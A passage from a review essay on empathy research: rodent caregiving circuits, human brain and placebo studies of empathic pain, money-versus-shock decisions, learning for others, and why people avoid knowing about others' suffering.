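| Activation of the amygdala cells with light | Approach and grooming, even of a healthy cage-mate; licking of the sore spot only if the cage-mate was in pain |
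| Silencing of the amygdala cells' connections to the ventral tegmental area | Later and less grooming |
| Activation of those connections | More grooming; preference for the place where the light was on; less stress near a mouse in pain |

The last row matters most for reward. Mice chose to stay where the light activated these connections, so the activity itself is rewarding. If grooming a distressed companion normally produces the same activity, the reward is real and would sustain the grooming even if the mouse made no mistaken prediction about its own pain. That grooming is rewarding in this way is an inference, because Geng and colleagues produced the preference artificially, with no companion in pain. Activating the amygdala cells also made a mouse perform licking movements when it was alone, so these cells partly control the movements of grooming as well as any wish to groom.

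In *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the work, Fadok (2026) points out that nobody knows which sensory signals activate the vasopressin cells. The pathway may specialize in care, or it may turn any kind of social excitement into friendly contact. Geng and colleagues did most of the experiments on males with familiar companions, although vasopressin works differently in the two sexes. The pathway is in roughly the right place for Byrnes's circuit, but no experiment has shown that it responds to learned concepts.

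Consoling a stranger may be less rewarding. In *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making* (2025), Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues gave female mice one kind of food while they met a stranger and another while they were with an object. They later preferred the food from the social meeting. The mice groomed and sniffed a stranger more if it had just had shocks, but they then showed a weaker preference for the food from that meeting. The sight of distress may have been unpleasant enough to outweigh any pleasure in grooming, so this doesn't show that the grooming itself was unrewarding.

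### The other's state or the cue

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues offer a selfish explanation of their own results, in which a neighbour's reaction to a shock upsets the actor or makes it fear for its own safety, and the actor changes levers to stop this. Rats will also change levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light. The control with random shocks can't rule out this explanation, because a rat that minds only its neighbour's squeak must also learn which lever causes it.

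Some researchers hope to answer the objection by making it harder to help. In *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) define altruism by the burden it puts on the helper. They placed pups on the far side of a pool of water, which mice dislike. Females that had never given birth crossed water 20 millimetres deep to fetch pups that were not their own, and did so more readily than the mothers. In a later test, four females also bit open tubes with pups inside and carried pups back to the nest, so they weren't just interested in the tubes. Such obstacles show how strong a motive is, but not what it is for, because a mouse might also cross a pool to stop a sound it found unbearable.

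A better test would give the animal an easy way to remove the cue without helping. Psychologists have done this with people. Some participants help only if they would otherwise have to watch the suffering, while others help even when they don't have to watch. For a rat, one lever could stop its neighbour's shocks and another could close a soundproof, opaque shutter between them. A rat that wanted only its own relief should use whichever lever was easier to press. If it reliably stopped the shocks even when the shutter lever was easier, its behaviour would be hard to explain as removing a cue. None of the rodent experiments above gave the animals this choice.

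Experimenters could also keep the cue the same and change what the rat has reason to believe about its neighbour. Suppose a rat has learned from its own experience that a plastic sheet over the floor makes shocks harmless. It then sees its neighbour on either a bare floor or a covered one, and pressing a lever plays the same recorded squeak in both cases. A rat that only dislikes the squeak should avoid the lever equally on both floors, but one that infers its neighbour's pain should avoid it more when the neighbour's floor is bare. The rat must never have seen another rat on either floor before the test, or it could have learned which floor goes with distress.

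The existing experiments only partly separate the demonstrator's state from its cues. When Atsak and colleagues protected the demonstrator with a plastic sheet, or Geng and colleagues numbed its pain, the observer reacted less, but the demonstrator also had less reason to squeak, freeze or flinch. The observer could therefore have responded only to the change in these cues.

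## Human brain and drug studies of empathy for pain

People can learn from an arbitrary symbol that someone else is in pain, so experiments on people can leave out the squeaks and flinches that complicate the animal studies. Singer and colleagues (2004), in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, scanned the brains of 16 women whose partners were in the same room. Sometimes the woman received a painful shock, and sometimes a signal indicated that her partner was receiving one. The signal didn't look or sound like pain, so a woman who reacted to it must have been using what she had learned about its meaning.

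The women's own shocks and the signal for their partners' shocks both activated the front of the insula (a region folded into the side of the brain), part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the brainstem and the cerebellum. Only the women's own shocks activated the back of the insula, the sensorimotor cortex and a part of the cingulate farther back. Activity in the shared parts of the insula and cingulate was stronger in women who scored higher for empathy. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves the *affective* side of pain (how unpleasant it is) but not its *sensory* side (where it is and what it feels like).

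In *Empathy, Pain and Attention*, Wu, Kirmse and colleagues (2017) also used abstract symbols and recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 couples. Symbols that predicted pain produced larger responses than symbols that predicted a harmless stimulus. This increase had similar timing and scalp position whether the coming pain was the participant's own or their partner's. Researchers usually interpret these responses as signs of attention, so the symbols had become important to the participants but not necessarily unpleasant.

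Meta-analyses have since found the same core regions. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* (Timmers, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that includes the front of the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex, but notes that empathy for other unpleasant feelings involves a similar network. The sensory side of pain may matter more when people can see the injury. *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors* (2018) describes an experiment in which Avenanti used magnetic pulses over the motor cortex to make participants' muscles twitch. When participants saw a needle pierce someone else's muscle, the twitches weakened in their own corresponding muscle, and this weakening correlated with their ratings of the pain's sensory qualities. The listener can't see his friend's body, so experiments with symbols are closer to his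 case.

### Shared activity and shared codes

Brain scans combine the activity of thousands of neurons in each voxel (a small cube of brain), so felt and witnessed pain could activate different neurons in the same voxel. Even if both activate the same neurons, the reason may have little to do with pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of over 3,500 imaging studies in which the front of the insula and the upper part of the anterior cingulate were among the most frequently active regions across all kinds of tasks.

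Researchers therefore compare patterns across many voxels. Suppose each unit of felt pain raises activity by 2 in voxel A and 0.2 in voxel C, while each unit of witnessed pain raises it by 2 in voxel B and 0.2 in voxel C. Average activity rises equally in both cases, so the region looks shared. But a decoder trained to estimate felt pain would rely almost entirely on voxel A. If the voxels are equally noisy, the best weights for A, B and C are proportional to 2, 0 and 0.2. With exactly those weights, the decoder's output rises by 4.04 for each unit of felt pain but only 0.04 for each unit of witnessed pain.

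Krishnan and colleagues applied painful heat to the forearms and feet of 28 people. They also showed the participants pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine that the injuries were their own. The researchers measured felt pain with a brain pattern from earlier studies and trained a new pattern to measure witnessed pain. They then tested how often each pattern could distinguish high from low pain, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

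| | High or low felt pain | High or low witnessed pain |
|---|---|---|
| Felt-pain pattern | 100% | 32% |
| Witnessed-pain pattern | 64% | 100% |

Neither the 32% nor the 64% differs significantly from guessing. The witnessed-pain pattern relied on the amygdala and regions active during mentalizing. Even within the parts of the insula and cingulate that responded to both kinds of pain, decoders trained on one kind were right on the other less than 54% of the time. This is strong evidence that the two codes are mostly different, especially since imagining the injuries as one's own should have made them more alike.

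This doesn't exclude a small shared part. In the example above, voxel C carries information about both kinds of pain, but a decoder that relies on voxel A hardly uses voxel C. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the most sensitive way to search for a shared code would be to train a decoder on both kinds of pain together. A later study, *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (2020), found some overlap. Patterns in the middle of the insula generalized between pictures of injuries and pictures of pained faces, and could also predict people's own heat pain. They did not respond to upsetting pictures without pain, so general arousal is an unlikely explanation. On balance, felt and witnessed pain seem to have mostly separate codes with a limited overlap, which fits the mixture of cells that Carrillo and colleagues found in the rat cingulate.

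### Recordings from inside the insula

Some people with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains while doctors prepare for surgery, so researchers can record electrical activity directly. Suggestive evidence from the cingulate cortex came before such recordings from the insula. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes recordings from patients whose cingulate neurons responded both to painful stimulation and to the sight of someone else receiving it.

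In *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*, Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022) recorded from the insula of seven patients. The patients watched two-second videos of a woman's face as she received a shock, or of her hand as a belt hit it, and rated her pain. Fast electrical activity rose with the rating at 27 of 85 recording sites, compared with about four expected by chance. The rise was clear only when the pain seemed at least moderate. The researchers also found 13 neurons that fired more while the woman was in pain, and eight of these fired more as the rating increased.

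These responses followed the belt's motion as it struck the hand but not as it rose beforehand, so they were not just responses to movement. Soyman and colleagues also doubt that the insula only signals that something important is happening. Ten sites tracked the woman's pain in the hand videos but not the face videos, six did the reverse, and five tracked it in both. This mix would be surprising if every part of the insula signalled importance in the same way.

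The five sites that tracked pain in both kinds of video are the most interesting, because a site that responds only to hands may be representing a cue and not the woman's pain. A decoder trained on the hand videos predicted ratings of the face videos with a correlation of 0.34, and one trained on the face videos predicted ratings of the hand videos with a correlation of 0.39. Without those five sites, neither prediction was statistically significant. So a few places in the insula may represent how much another person is hurting, however the observer finds out. But the experiment didn't test other emotions or the patients' own pain, so it can't show that these sites are specific to pain or that they also respond when the patient is hurting. Soyman and colleagues mention that the insula and the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex are the only parts of the cortex where electrical stimulation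 can cause painful sensations, which connects the region, though not these particular sites, to felt pain.

### Reducing people's own pain

If people use their own pain system to respond to others' pain, reducing their own pain should reduce that response too. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, tested this by giving 49 people an inert treatment described as a strong painkiller and comparing them with 53 people who did not get it. Participants received shocks on the hand and were led to believe that another person, who was working for the researchers, received them too. An arrow showed who was next, and its colour showed whether the shock would hurt. On the other person's turns, participants then saw a photograph of that person's face looking pained or neutral.

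The placebo reduced participants' ratings of their own pain, of the other person's pain, and of how unpleasant it was to see the other person shocked. It also reduced activity in the front of the insula and the middle of the cingulate, by 0.46 standard deviations when participants were shocked and 0.40 when the other person was. The researchers had made it clear that the treatment would not change the other person's pain.

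In a second experiment, all 50 people received the placebo painkiller. Half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors through which the body's own opioids relieve pain, and half took an inert pill. Naltrexone raised all three ratings to about the level reported by people in the first experiment who received no placebo.

The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations. The last row is from a later experiment that measured changes within the same people, so its effect sizes aren't directly comparable with the others.

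| Comparison | People | Own pain | Other's pain | Unpleasantness of watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo painkiller against none (Rütgen and colleagues) | 102 | −0.79 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Naltrexone against inert pill, after a placebo painkiller (Rütgen and colleagues) | 50 | +0.62 | +0.70 | +0.63 |
| Naltrexone against inert pill, with no placebo painkiller (Braunstein and colleagues) | 35 | −0.43 | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |

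Rütgen and colleagues' results are good evidence that changing how much pain people feel also changes how they respond to others' pain. They are weaker evidence that both kinds of pain use the same neural machinery, because someone whose own shocks feel mild may infer that the shocks are mild for everyone. That would be *self-reference*, estimating another's reward by applying the model of one's own reward to the other's situation. The estimate could then make watching the other person less unpleasant, even if separate neurons represent the two people's pain.

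The coloured arrows could also explain the result. A red arrow meant a painful shock for whoever it pointed to, so red had often come just before the participant's own pain. In the two-feature model, the colour would act like *pain present* and the arrow's direction like *pain is mine*. If the participant's own shocks hurt less, a red arrow would become less unpleasant, even when it pointed at someone else. Comparing painful with harmless shocks doesn't remove this effect, because the harmless ones had a green arrow.

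The naltrexone result can't rule out either explanation, since the drug also restored the participants' own pain. Rütgen and colleagues acknowledge that naltrexone's effect on empathy may have been indirect. They also excluded ten people in the placebo group for whom the treatment had not worked, so the remaining members may have been more suggestible than the comparison group.

Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to remove the influence of expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inert pill in another, and told them that both pills would improve the brain scans. On naltrexone, participants rated their own pain from shocks lower and found another person's pain less unpleasant to watch. Both ratings fell, which gives some support to a common mechanism. But the researchers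 had expected naltrexone to make shocks hurt more, a separate test with cold water found no change in pain, and a technical fault made the scans unusable.

Braunstein and colleagues say that the earlier placebo studies all came from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. They cite similar findings by another group that used acetaminophen, a common painkiller. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* (2021) also reports that a placebo reduced people's responses to both their own pain and other people's.

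### Only the unpleasantness of pain?

Reducing pain in just one hand can help show whether people share the bodily sensation of another's pain. In *Another's pain in my brain*, Hartmann, Rütgen and colleagues (2021) put a placebo gel on the right hands of 45 people, after excluding those who didn't respond to it. Shocks then hurt less on the right hand than on the left. But when participants saw someone else receive shocks, neither their ratings nor their brain activity depended on which hand was shocked. If people simulated another's pain in the matching part of their own body, pain in the other person's right hand should have affected them less.

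This experiment compared one hand with the other and had no group without a placebo, so it could have missed a general loss of empathy. A second experiment by the same laboratory suggests that it may have. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) used pictures of injuries and again found no effect specific to the treated hand, but the placebo seemed to lower empathy in general. This result fits better with the idea that people share how bad another person's pain feels than with the idea that they share where it is felt.

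One result from another laboratory complicates this conclusion. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (2020) reports that a placebo reduced activity at the back of the insula, a region that had responded only to a woman's own pain in Singer and colleagues' experiment.

The feeling people share when they empathize with someone in pain may also not be specific to pain. According to the University of Vienna's *New paper on empathy for pain* (2021), a placebo made unpleasant touch less unpleasant and reduced empathy for others who experienced it. An opioid blocker cancelled the placebo's effects on pain and on empathy for pain, but not its effects on touch. The placebo therefore seems to work partly by dulling unpleasant feelings of many kinds and partly through an opioid mechanism more specific to pain.

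### People who feel no pain, or feel other people's

In Danziger and colleagues' experiment, the insula and cingulate cortex of people born unable to feel pain still responded to the pain of others. Hartmann, Rütgen and colleagues add that such people have about as much general empathy as anyone else, but that their ratings of the pain in pictures are lower and more variable. Feeling pain therefore doesn't seem necessary for caring about it, but it probably helps people judge how bad it is. Touch seems to be similar, since Rütgen and colleagues cite patients who can't feel a certain kind of pleasant touch and can't empathize accurately with people experiencing it.

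Evidence from people who have never felt pain also makes brain scans harder to interpret, because cingulate activity during someone else's pain can't by itself show that the observer is reusing a memory of pain. Rütgen and colleagues cite more direct evidence that the insula matters, from patients with insula damage who have less empathy for pain. But the insula has many other functions, so these patients' reduced empathy may not come from a failure to simulate pain.

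At the other extreme, some people report feeling pain themselves when they see others hurt. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) distinguishes people who feel this pain at a particular place on the body from those who have a more general unpleasant feeling. The first group also differs from others in an electrical brain signal from the sensorimotor regions. The paper suggests that both groups separate their own states less from those of others. In the two-feature model, such a reaction should last, because a real punishment follows each sight of another's pain. But most people don't feel pain in this way, so this reaction can't explain concern for others in general.

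People with psychopathy show that someone can be able to respond to others' feelings without doing so much. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues compared 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people. Participants watched videos of hands touching each other in affectionate, painful or rejecting ways, and later experienced similar touches themselves. When the offenders simply watched, the brain regions that respond to being touched in these ways were less active than in the other group. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of this difference disappeared.

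This counts against the idea that empathy follows automatically from representing oneself and others similarly. The offenders could evidently activate those representations, so something else must affect whether they do so spontaneously. In Byrnes's account, it could be a weak social attention reflex or low arousal. Alternatively, the instruction may just have led the offenders to imagine the touches happening to themselves. Either way, if they respond to others' feelings only when someone asks them to, those feelings will rarely affect how they behave.

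### From a response to a motive

Soyman and colleagues' recordings and Krishnan and colleagues' witnessed-pain pattern measure how much pain the observer thinks someone is in, which is something like the feeling term in the simplified formula for Byrnes's circuit. They don't measure whether the observer wants the pain to stop, so they don't track the reward.

Ratings of unpleasantness are closer to a punishment, but the feeling doesn't determine what a person will do. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* notes that sharing another's pain can lead to concern or to personal distress that gets in the way of helping. Krishnan and colleagues add that many people will inflict considerable pain on an innocent person when an authority tells them to, so other motives can easily override the unpleasantness they feel.

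Participants in the shock experiments could not help the other person, so their motives are as unclear as those of the rats behind the divider. To learn about motives, researchers have to let people act, for example by offering them money to let someone else receive a shock.

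## Human experiments on choosing and learning for others

The amount of money someone will give up to prevent another's pain roughly measures how much that pain matters to them. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues divided 160 people into deciders and receivers, who never learned each other's identity. Each decider, sitting alone, made about 150 choices between a smaller sum of money with fewer electric shocks and a larger sum with more. PsyPost gives the example of 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The decider always kept the money, but the shocks went to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half. The researchers matched the strength of the shocks to each person's pain threshold.

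### The price of a stranger's pain

Crockett and colleagues used a model to estimate how each decider traded money against pain. In simplified form, it gives the option with more money and more shocks this value relative to the other option:

```
value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks
```

A higher value makes the decider more likely to take the extra money. The number κ measures harm aversion. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a little more money, and someone with a κ of 1 would give up any amount of money to avoid one shock. The two terms balance when the extra money per extra shock is κ/(1 − κ), which is the decider's exchange rate between money and pain. According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, the best model gave each decider one κ for their own pain and another for the receiver's.

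Suppose a decider has a κ of 1/2 for her own pain and 2/3 for the receiver's, so that her price per shock is £1 for herself and £2 for the receiver. If she were offered £5 for three more shocks, as in PsyPost's example, she would get about £1.67 per shock. She would usually accept this if the shocks were hers and refuse if they were the receiver's. These κ values are invented, but the two-to-one price ratio is realistic. The University of Oxford reports that people gave up twice as much money on average to spare a stranger as to spare themselves, even though their decisions were secret. Fradera (2014), in *A shocking result*, adds that deciders took longer over choices that affected the receiver, and that those who slowed down more tended to choose more kindly.

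People do not generally care more about a stranger's pain than about their own. In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) had 63 people accept or reject offers of money that came with shocks, and varied who got the money and who got the shocks. The participants knew that some of the offers they accepted would be carried out.

| Who gets the money | Who gets the shocks | Weight of shocks relative to money |
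|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | Below 1 |
| Participant | Other person | About 1 |
| Other person | Other person | About 1 |
| Other person | Participant | Well above 1 |

The first two rows replicate Crockett and colleagues' result. But people were most reluctant to accept shocks when someone else would get the money, which is hard to reconcile with valuing others above oneself. Participants who gave up a lot to spare the other person pain were no more willing than the rest to accept shocks to earn that person money.

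People may demand more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves because profit from hurting someone else feels tainted. Volz and colleagues describe brain scans by Crockett's group in which part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the money people made by harming others, but not the money they made by harming themselves. Communication between this region and the striatum, which responds to rewards, was associated with a change in the striatum's response to the money. If so, people would demand more partly because the money is less rewarding to them, rather than because the other person's pain is more punishing.

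This is probably not the whole explanation, because people gave the shocks about the same weight when the other person got the money (third row of the table) and they had no profit to feel bad about. The difference in acceptance rates between the second and third rows fell just short of statistical significance, though, so profit may have some effect. Deciders may also be allowing for error. They know how much a shock hurts them but can only guess how much it hurts someone else, and guessing too low would be worse than guessing too high.

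How people view their own action matters too. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) reports that participants' extra concern for the other person almost disappeared when they chose between shocks and losing money, rather than between shocks and gaining it. Oxytocin restored that concern and made participants more inclined to see the task as harming others. If the price of the other's pain depended only on how bad that pain seemed, switching from gains to losses should have changed the price of both people's pain in the same way. The experiments therefore seem to measure harm aversion at least as much as sympathy.

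Imaginary shocks give a similar result. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, online participants chose the option with fewer shocks and less money 46% of the time when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% of the time when they were for themselves. Because nobody would actually be shocked, some of the effect probably comes from people's ideas of how they ought to choose.

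### Learning what hurts or helps someone else

Crockett's deciders knew what each option would do, but in ordinary life people often have to learn this. If another person's pain is punishing, it should train behaviour much as one's own pain does. Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2020) tested this with 96 men in *When Implicit Prosociality Trumps Selfishness*. On each trial, a participant chose between two abstract symbols, one with a 30% chance of causing a painful shock and the other 70%. In some blocks he received the shocks himself, and in others they appeared to go to another man, who was working for the researchers.

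Participants made the better choice, given what they had seen so far, about 79% of the time. They did slightly better for the other man than for themselves, at about 81% versus 78% according to the researchers' statistical model.

Someone can do better at this task by learning differently or by acting more consistently on what he has learned. Lengersdorff and colleagues separated the two with a model that learns much as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does, at a learning rate α. A second number, β, sets how strongly the difference in value affects the next choice:

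```
chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))
```

If the values are 0.7 and 0.3, someone with a β of 3 chooses the better symbol 77% of the time, and someone with a β of 4 chooses it 83% of the time. The men's β was higher when they were choosing for the other man, but there was little sign that α differed. They seem to have learned at about the same rate for themselves and for him, but chosen less erratically when he was at risk. This could be because they took his pain more seriously, or because expecting a shock to one's own hand makes it harder to concentrate.

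When the reward is money, however, people usually learn more slowly for others than for themselves. Lengersdorff and colleagues cite an experiment by Lockwood and colleagues (2016) in which the difference was considerable. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* (Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in 75 adults aged 18 to 36. But 77 people aged 60 to 80 showed no reliable difference, mainly because they learned more slowly for themselves than the younger group did. The other person was a stranger whom participants had only waved to from behind a door, and he would not know that their choices could earn him a bonus.

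Cutler and colleagues also included blocks in which nobody received the points, and both age groups still learned to choose the better symbol. People evidently like getting the answer right, so someone who learns to win money for a stranger may care about the stranger or may only want to choose correctly.

To isolate concern for the other person, researchers have to compare learning for someone with learning for no one. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025) reports this comparison in 28 people with damage to a region low in the front of the brain. Compared with healthy people and people with damage elsewhere, these patients were less accurate when another person benefited than when nobody did, and learned less from good outcomes. Lengersdorff and colleagues found the same region more active in men who chose more consistently for the other man, so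 it probably contributes something specific to valuing outcomes for others.

How quickly people learn for others is a poor guide to how kind they are. *Dissociating social reward learning and behavior in alcohol use disorder* (2025) found no relationship between such learning and generosity, in the laboratory or online. A model with a single learning rate for all beneficiaries fitted the data best. In *Empathy and Prosocial Learning*, 1,188 people learned on behalf of real people in need. Raising participants' empathy did not affect how well they learned, and empathic concern correlated only weakly with learning performance.

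People may also think less about consequences when they choose for others. Psychologists distinguish *model-free* choice, which repeats whatever has worked before, from *model-based* choice, which uses a learned model of the world to predict what each action will lead to. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) found that people relied on model-free values as much for others as for themselves, but updated them more slowly and did less model-based planning. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* suggests that relying on model-free choice can be useful, because harming people is nearly always forbidden and a habit of avoiding it saves thought. Habits work less well when the other person's needs are unusual. A man who brings soup to every sick friend may correctly infer that one of them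 feels awful, but not consider that she can't keep food down.

### Getting paid when someone else is happy

All these participants already cared about others to some degree. Yi Zhang at the University of Southern California led four online experiments that were designed to create some of that concern, reported in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025). The 1,500 participants, all adults in the United States, saw scenes from another person's life and gained or lost money after each one. Some gained money when the person was happy and lost money when the person was unhappy. For others it was the reverse.

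In *How the Brain Learns to Care*, Wachtel describes the scenes as cartoons of a character doing things like playing with a dog or falling off a bike. When participants later saw the character in new scenes with no money at stake, the congruent group reported more empathy. They also worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants picked gift cards for the character, and choosing a card the character liked sometimes lost them points. The congruent group more often picked the liked card anyway, or hesitated longer before picking the other.

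Zhang and colleagues proposed that people can attach value to the inferred state, *she is happy*. Any evidence for that state would then be rewarding, including kinds never paired with money, which would explain why the effect carried over to new scenes. Simpler theories of this kind link reward to a smile. A learner who has only come to like smiles gets nothing from hearing on the phone that a friend's biopsy was clear, and feels good when a miserable shop assistant smiles at a customer.

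An experiment described in *Neural mechanisms of modulations of empathy and altruism* also separates the other person's state from the cue. Participants saw equally pained faces, some of which they believed belonged to patients and others to actors, and they gave less money to the supposed actors. Nobody has run the comparable test on rats, with the recorded squeak and the covered floor.

Conditioning on mental states avoids part of the grounding problem raised at the start of this subject. The genome doesn't need to specify how to locate the concept of a friend's happiness, because money, food or a hug is already rewarding, and ordinary learning can pick out whatever in the world model predicts that reward. But, as Byrnes argued against Millidge's account, the learned value should fade once the rewards stop, and a short experiment can't show whether it eventually does.

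The same learning can also make people callous. For the incongruent group, the character's misery predicted a gain. The experiment by Englis and colleagues had a similar arrangement, and its observers came to respond to distress with indifference or worse. A difference between the two groups could therefore mean that the incongruent group came to care less, the other group came to care more, or both. Wachtel reports that the researchers suggest empathy grows more easily in families and teams, where one person's success often benefits everyone, than in competitive settings.

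Children certainly have the opportunity to come to care about others in this way. A cheerful parent plays and a miserable one may snap, so a parent's mood predicts a child's own rewards thousands of times before the child starts school. But the online participants were adults who already knew what happiness is and had cared about other people for decades, so the payments may have only directed an existing concern towards a new character, as wearing the same football shirt might. Byrnes's circuit is also compatible with people caring about whoever brings them good things, since whoever does so moves towards "friend" in that circuit.

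Evidence from young children doesn't yet decide between these possibilities. Dolan (2026) reports in *Toddlers are happier giving treats to others than receiving them, study finds* that toddlers showed more happiness when giving treats away than when getting them. Toddlers have had less time than older people to learn that others' happiness brings them rewards, which slightly favours an innate contribution, but they have also often been praised for sharing. A better test would follow children from infancy and measure how closely their own good and bad moments coincide with their caregivers' moods. If conditioning is the main source of concern for others, the children whose moments coincide most closely with those moods should become the most sympathetic, after allowing for the genes they share with their parents.

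### Avoiding the knowledge

Someone who finds another's suffering punishing can stop the punishment by helping, or by arranging not to notice. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which Byrnes thinks sympathy can fail to arise. They are easy to see in a commuter who passes a man begging outside a station:

- She is thinking about something else.
- She looks at him but doesn't really see a person, perhaps because his injuries hold her attention and not his face.
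- She regards him as an enemy, so his misery pleases her.
- He seems unimportant to her, so she feels little.
- She thinks he is fine, having heard that beggars make good money.

Any of these can happen innocently, but Byrnes argues that people also have a motive to bring them about, because sympathy for a suffering person is unpleasant. The commuter may use the other exit, or believe the story about rich beggars too readily.

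Economists have studied the simplest of these strategies, which is to avoid finding out how a choice affects someone else. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang gave participants a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. One option also gave another person $5 and the other gave that person $1, but participants could see which only by clicking a button, which was free. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44% chose without clicking. If the two arrangements are equally likely, participants who don't look give the other person $3 on average whichever option they pick, so they can take the $6 without feeling mean. Looking might reveal that taking the extra dollar would cost the other person $4.

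The finding that people avoid learning how their choices affect others is robust. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind version of the experiment, which makes it unlikely that people avoid the information mainly to look good to the experimenter. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided easily available information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

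These two figures give a rough idea of how many people were protecting themselves from their own sympathy or guilt. Assuming that those who looked behaved as they would have if they had been told, the whole drop comes from the 40% who didn't look, and 15.6/40, or 39%, of them would have been generous if informed. The other 61% would have been selfish anyway, so they had less to gain from not knowing.

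Some participants don't look at the information because they aren't paying attention. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to see the information, and fell further when seeing it was the default. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, since people readily chose to see the information when ignorance was the default but no longer gave them an excuse, and some stayed ignorant even when it cost them money.

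The games also involve little suffering. At worst, the other person gets $1, and a participant who would rather not know is probably avoiding guilt more than pity. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) tested empathy more directly. Participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards with photographs of people. One deck required them to describe the person's appearance, and the other required them to feel what the person felt. No money was at stake, and nobody asked them to help. On average, they picked the empathy deck only 35% of the time, according to TherapyToronto's *Study suggests people often avoid empathy because of the mental effort involved*.

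Participants avoided empathizing even when the people in the photographs were smiling. Vicarious punishment alone doesn't explain this, because sharing a stranger's joy should have appealed to them. Cameron and colleagues conclude that empathy takes mental effort and that people avoid the effort. They also found that the avoidance disappeared when participants were led to believe they were good at empathizing. Bohn, in *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*, reports similar avoidance of compassion, which doesn't require sharing the other person's feeling. People who look away from suffering may therefore sometimes be avoiding effort rather than pain.

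People can also know that a choice harms someone and still make it. Neuroscience News' *Juggling Morality While We Learn* describes an experiment in which participants learned that one option was better for them but hurt someone else. Those who kept choosing it understood the harm and could empathize with the victim, but their own gain outweighed their sympathy.

### Concern for things without feelings

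The opposite error is sympathy for something that has no feelings. Byrnes gives the silly example of trying to improve the welfare of teddy bears, and the serious one of Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA. He takes no position on whether people who campaign for insects are making this error. Their efforts are wasted only if insects can't feel.

People can attribute feelings even to things without faces. Chakroff and Young (2014) describe a cartoon by Heider and Simmel (1944) in which a small triangle shakes and darts away and a larger one goes after it. Viewers automatically see a bully and a victim because the shapes respond to each other's movements. An agent that infers feelings from its world model can therefore mistakenly attribute feelings to objects as easily as one with a crude face detector. Viewers know that triangles don't suffer, but this evidently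 doesn't stop the reaction, just as knowing that a film is fiction doesn't stop people from crying at it.

Byrnes thinks people have much less reason to make this error on purpose, since imagining more suffering usually makes them feel worse. Other people may cause it instead, because anyone who cares how a person feels can be manipulated by the feelings that person displays, real or faked.

A subtler mistake is to recognize that someone has feelings but misjudge them. Byrnes notes that people often want others to be in situations that they themselves would like, which is another form of self-reference. For example, an extrovert who throws a surprise party for a shy friend sincerely wants her to be happy, but may take her forced smile as proof that she is.

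### Why anyone looks

If not knowing is so comfortable, the surprising thing is that more than half of participants click the button. A small calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability *p* that another person is suffering. Knowing about the suffering would bring a punishment of *s*, which he can end by helping at a cost of *c*, and finding out takes an effort of *k*. While he doesn't know, the possibility troubles him only at a fraction *w* of its full weight. On average, staying ignorant costs him *pws* and looking costs *pc* + *k* (if helping costs less than the punishment), so looking is better when

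*p*(*ws* − *c*) > *k*.

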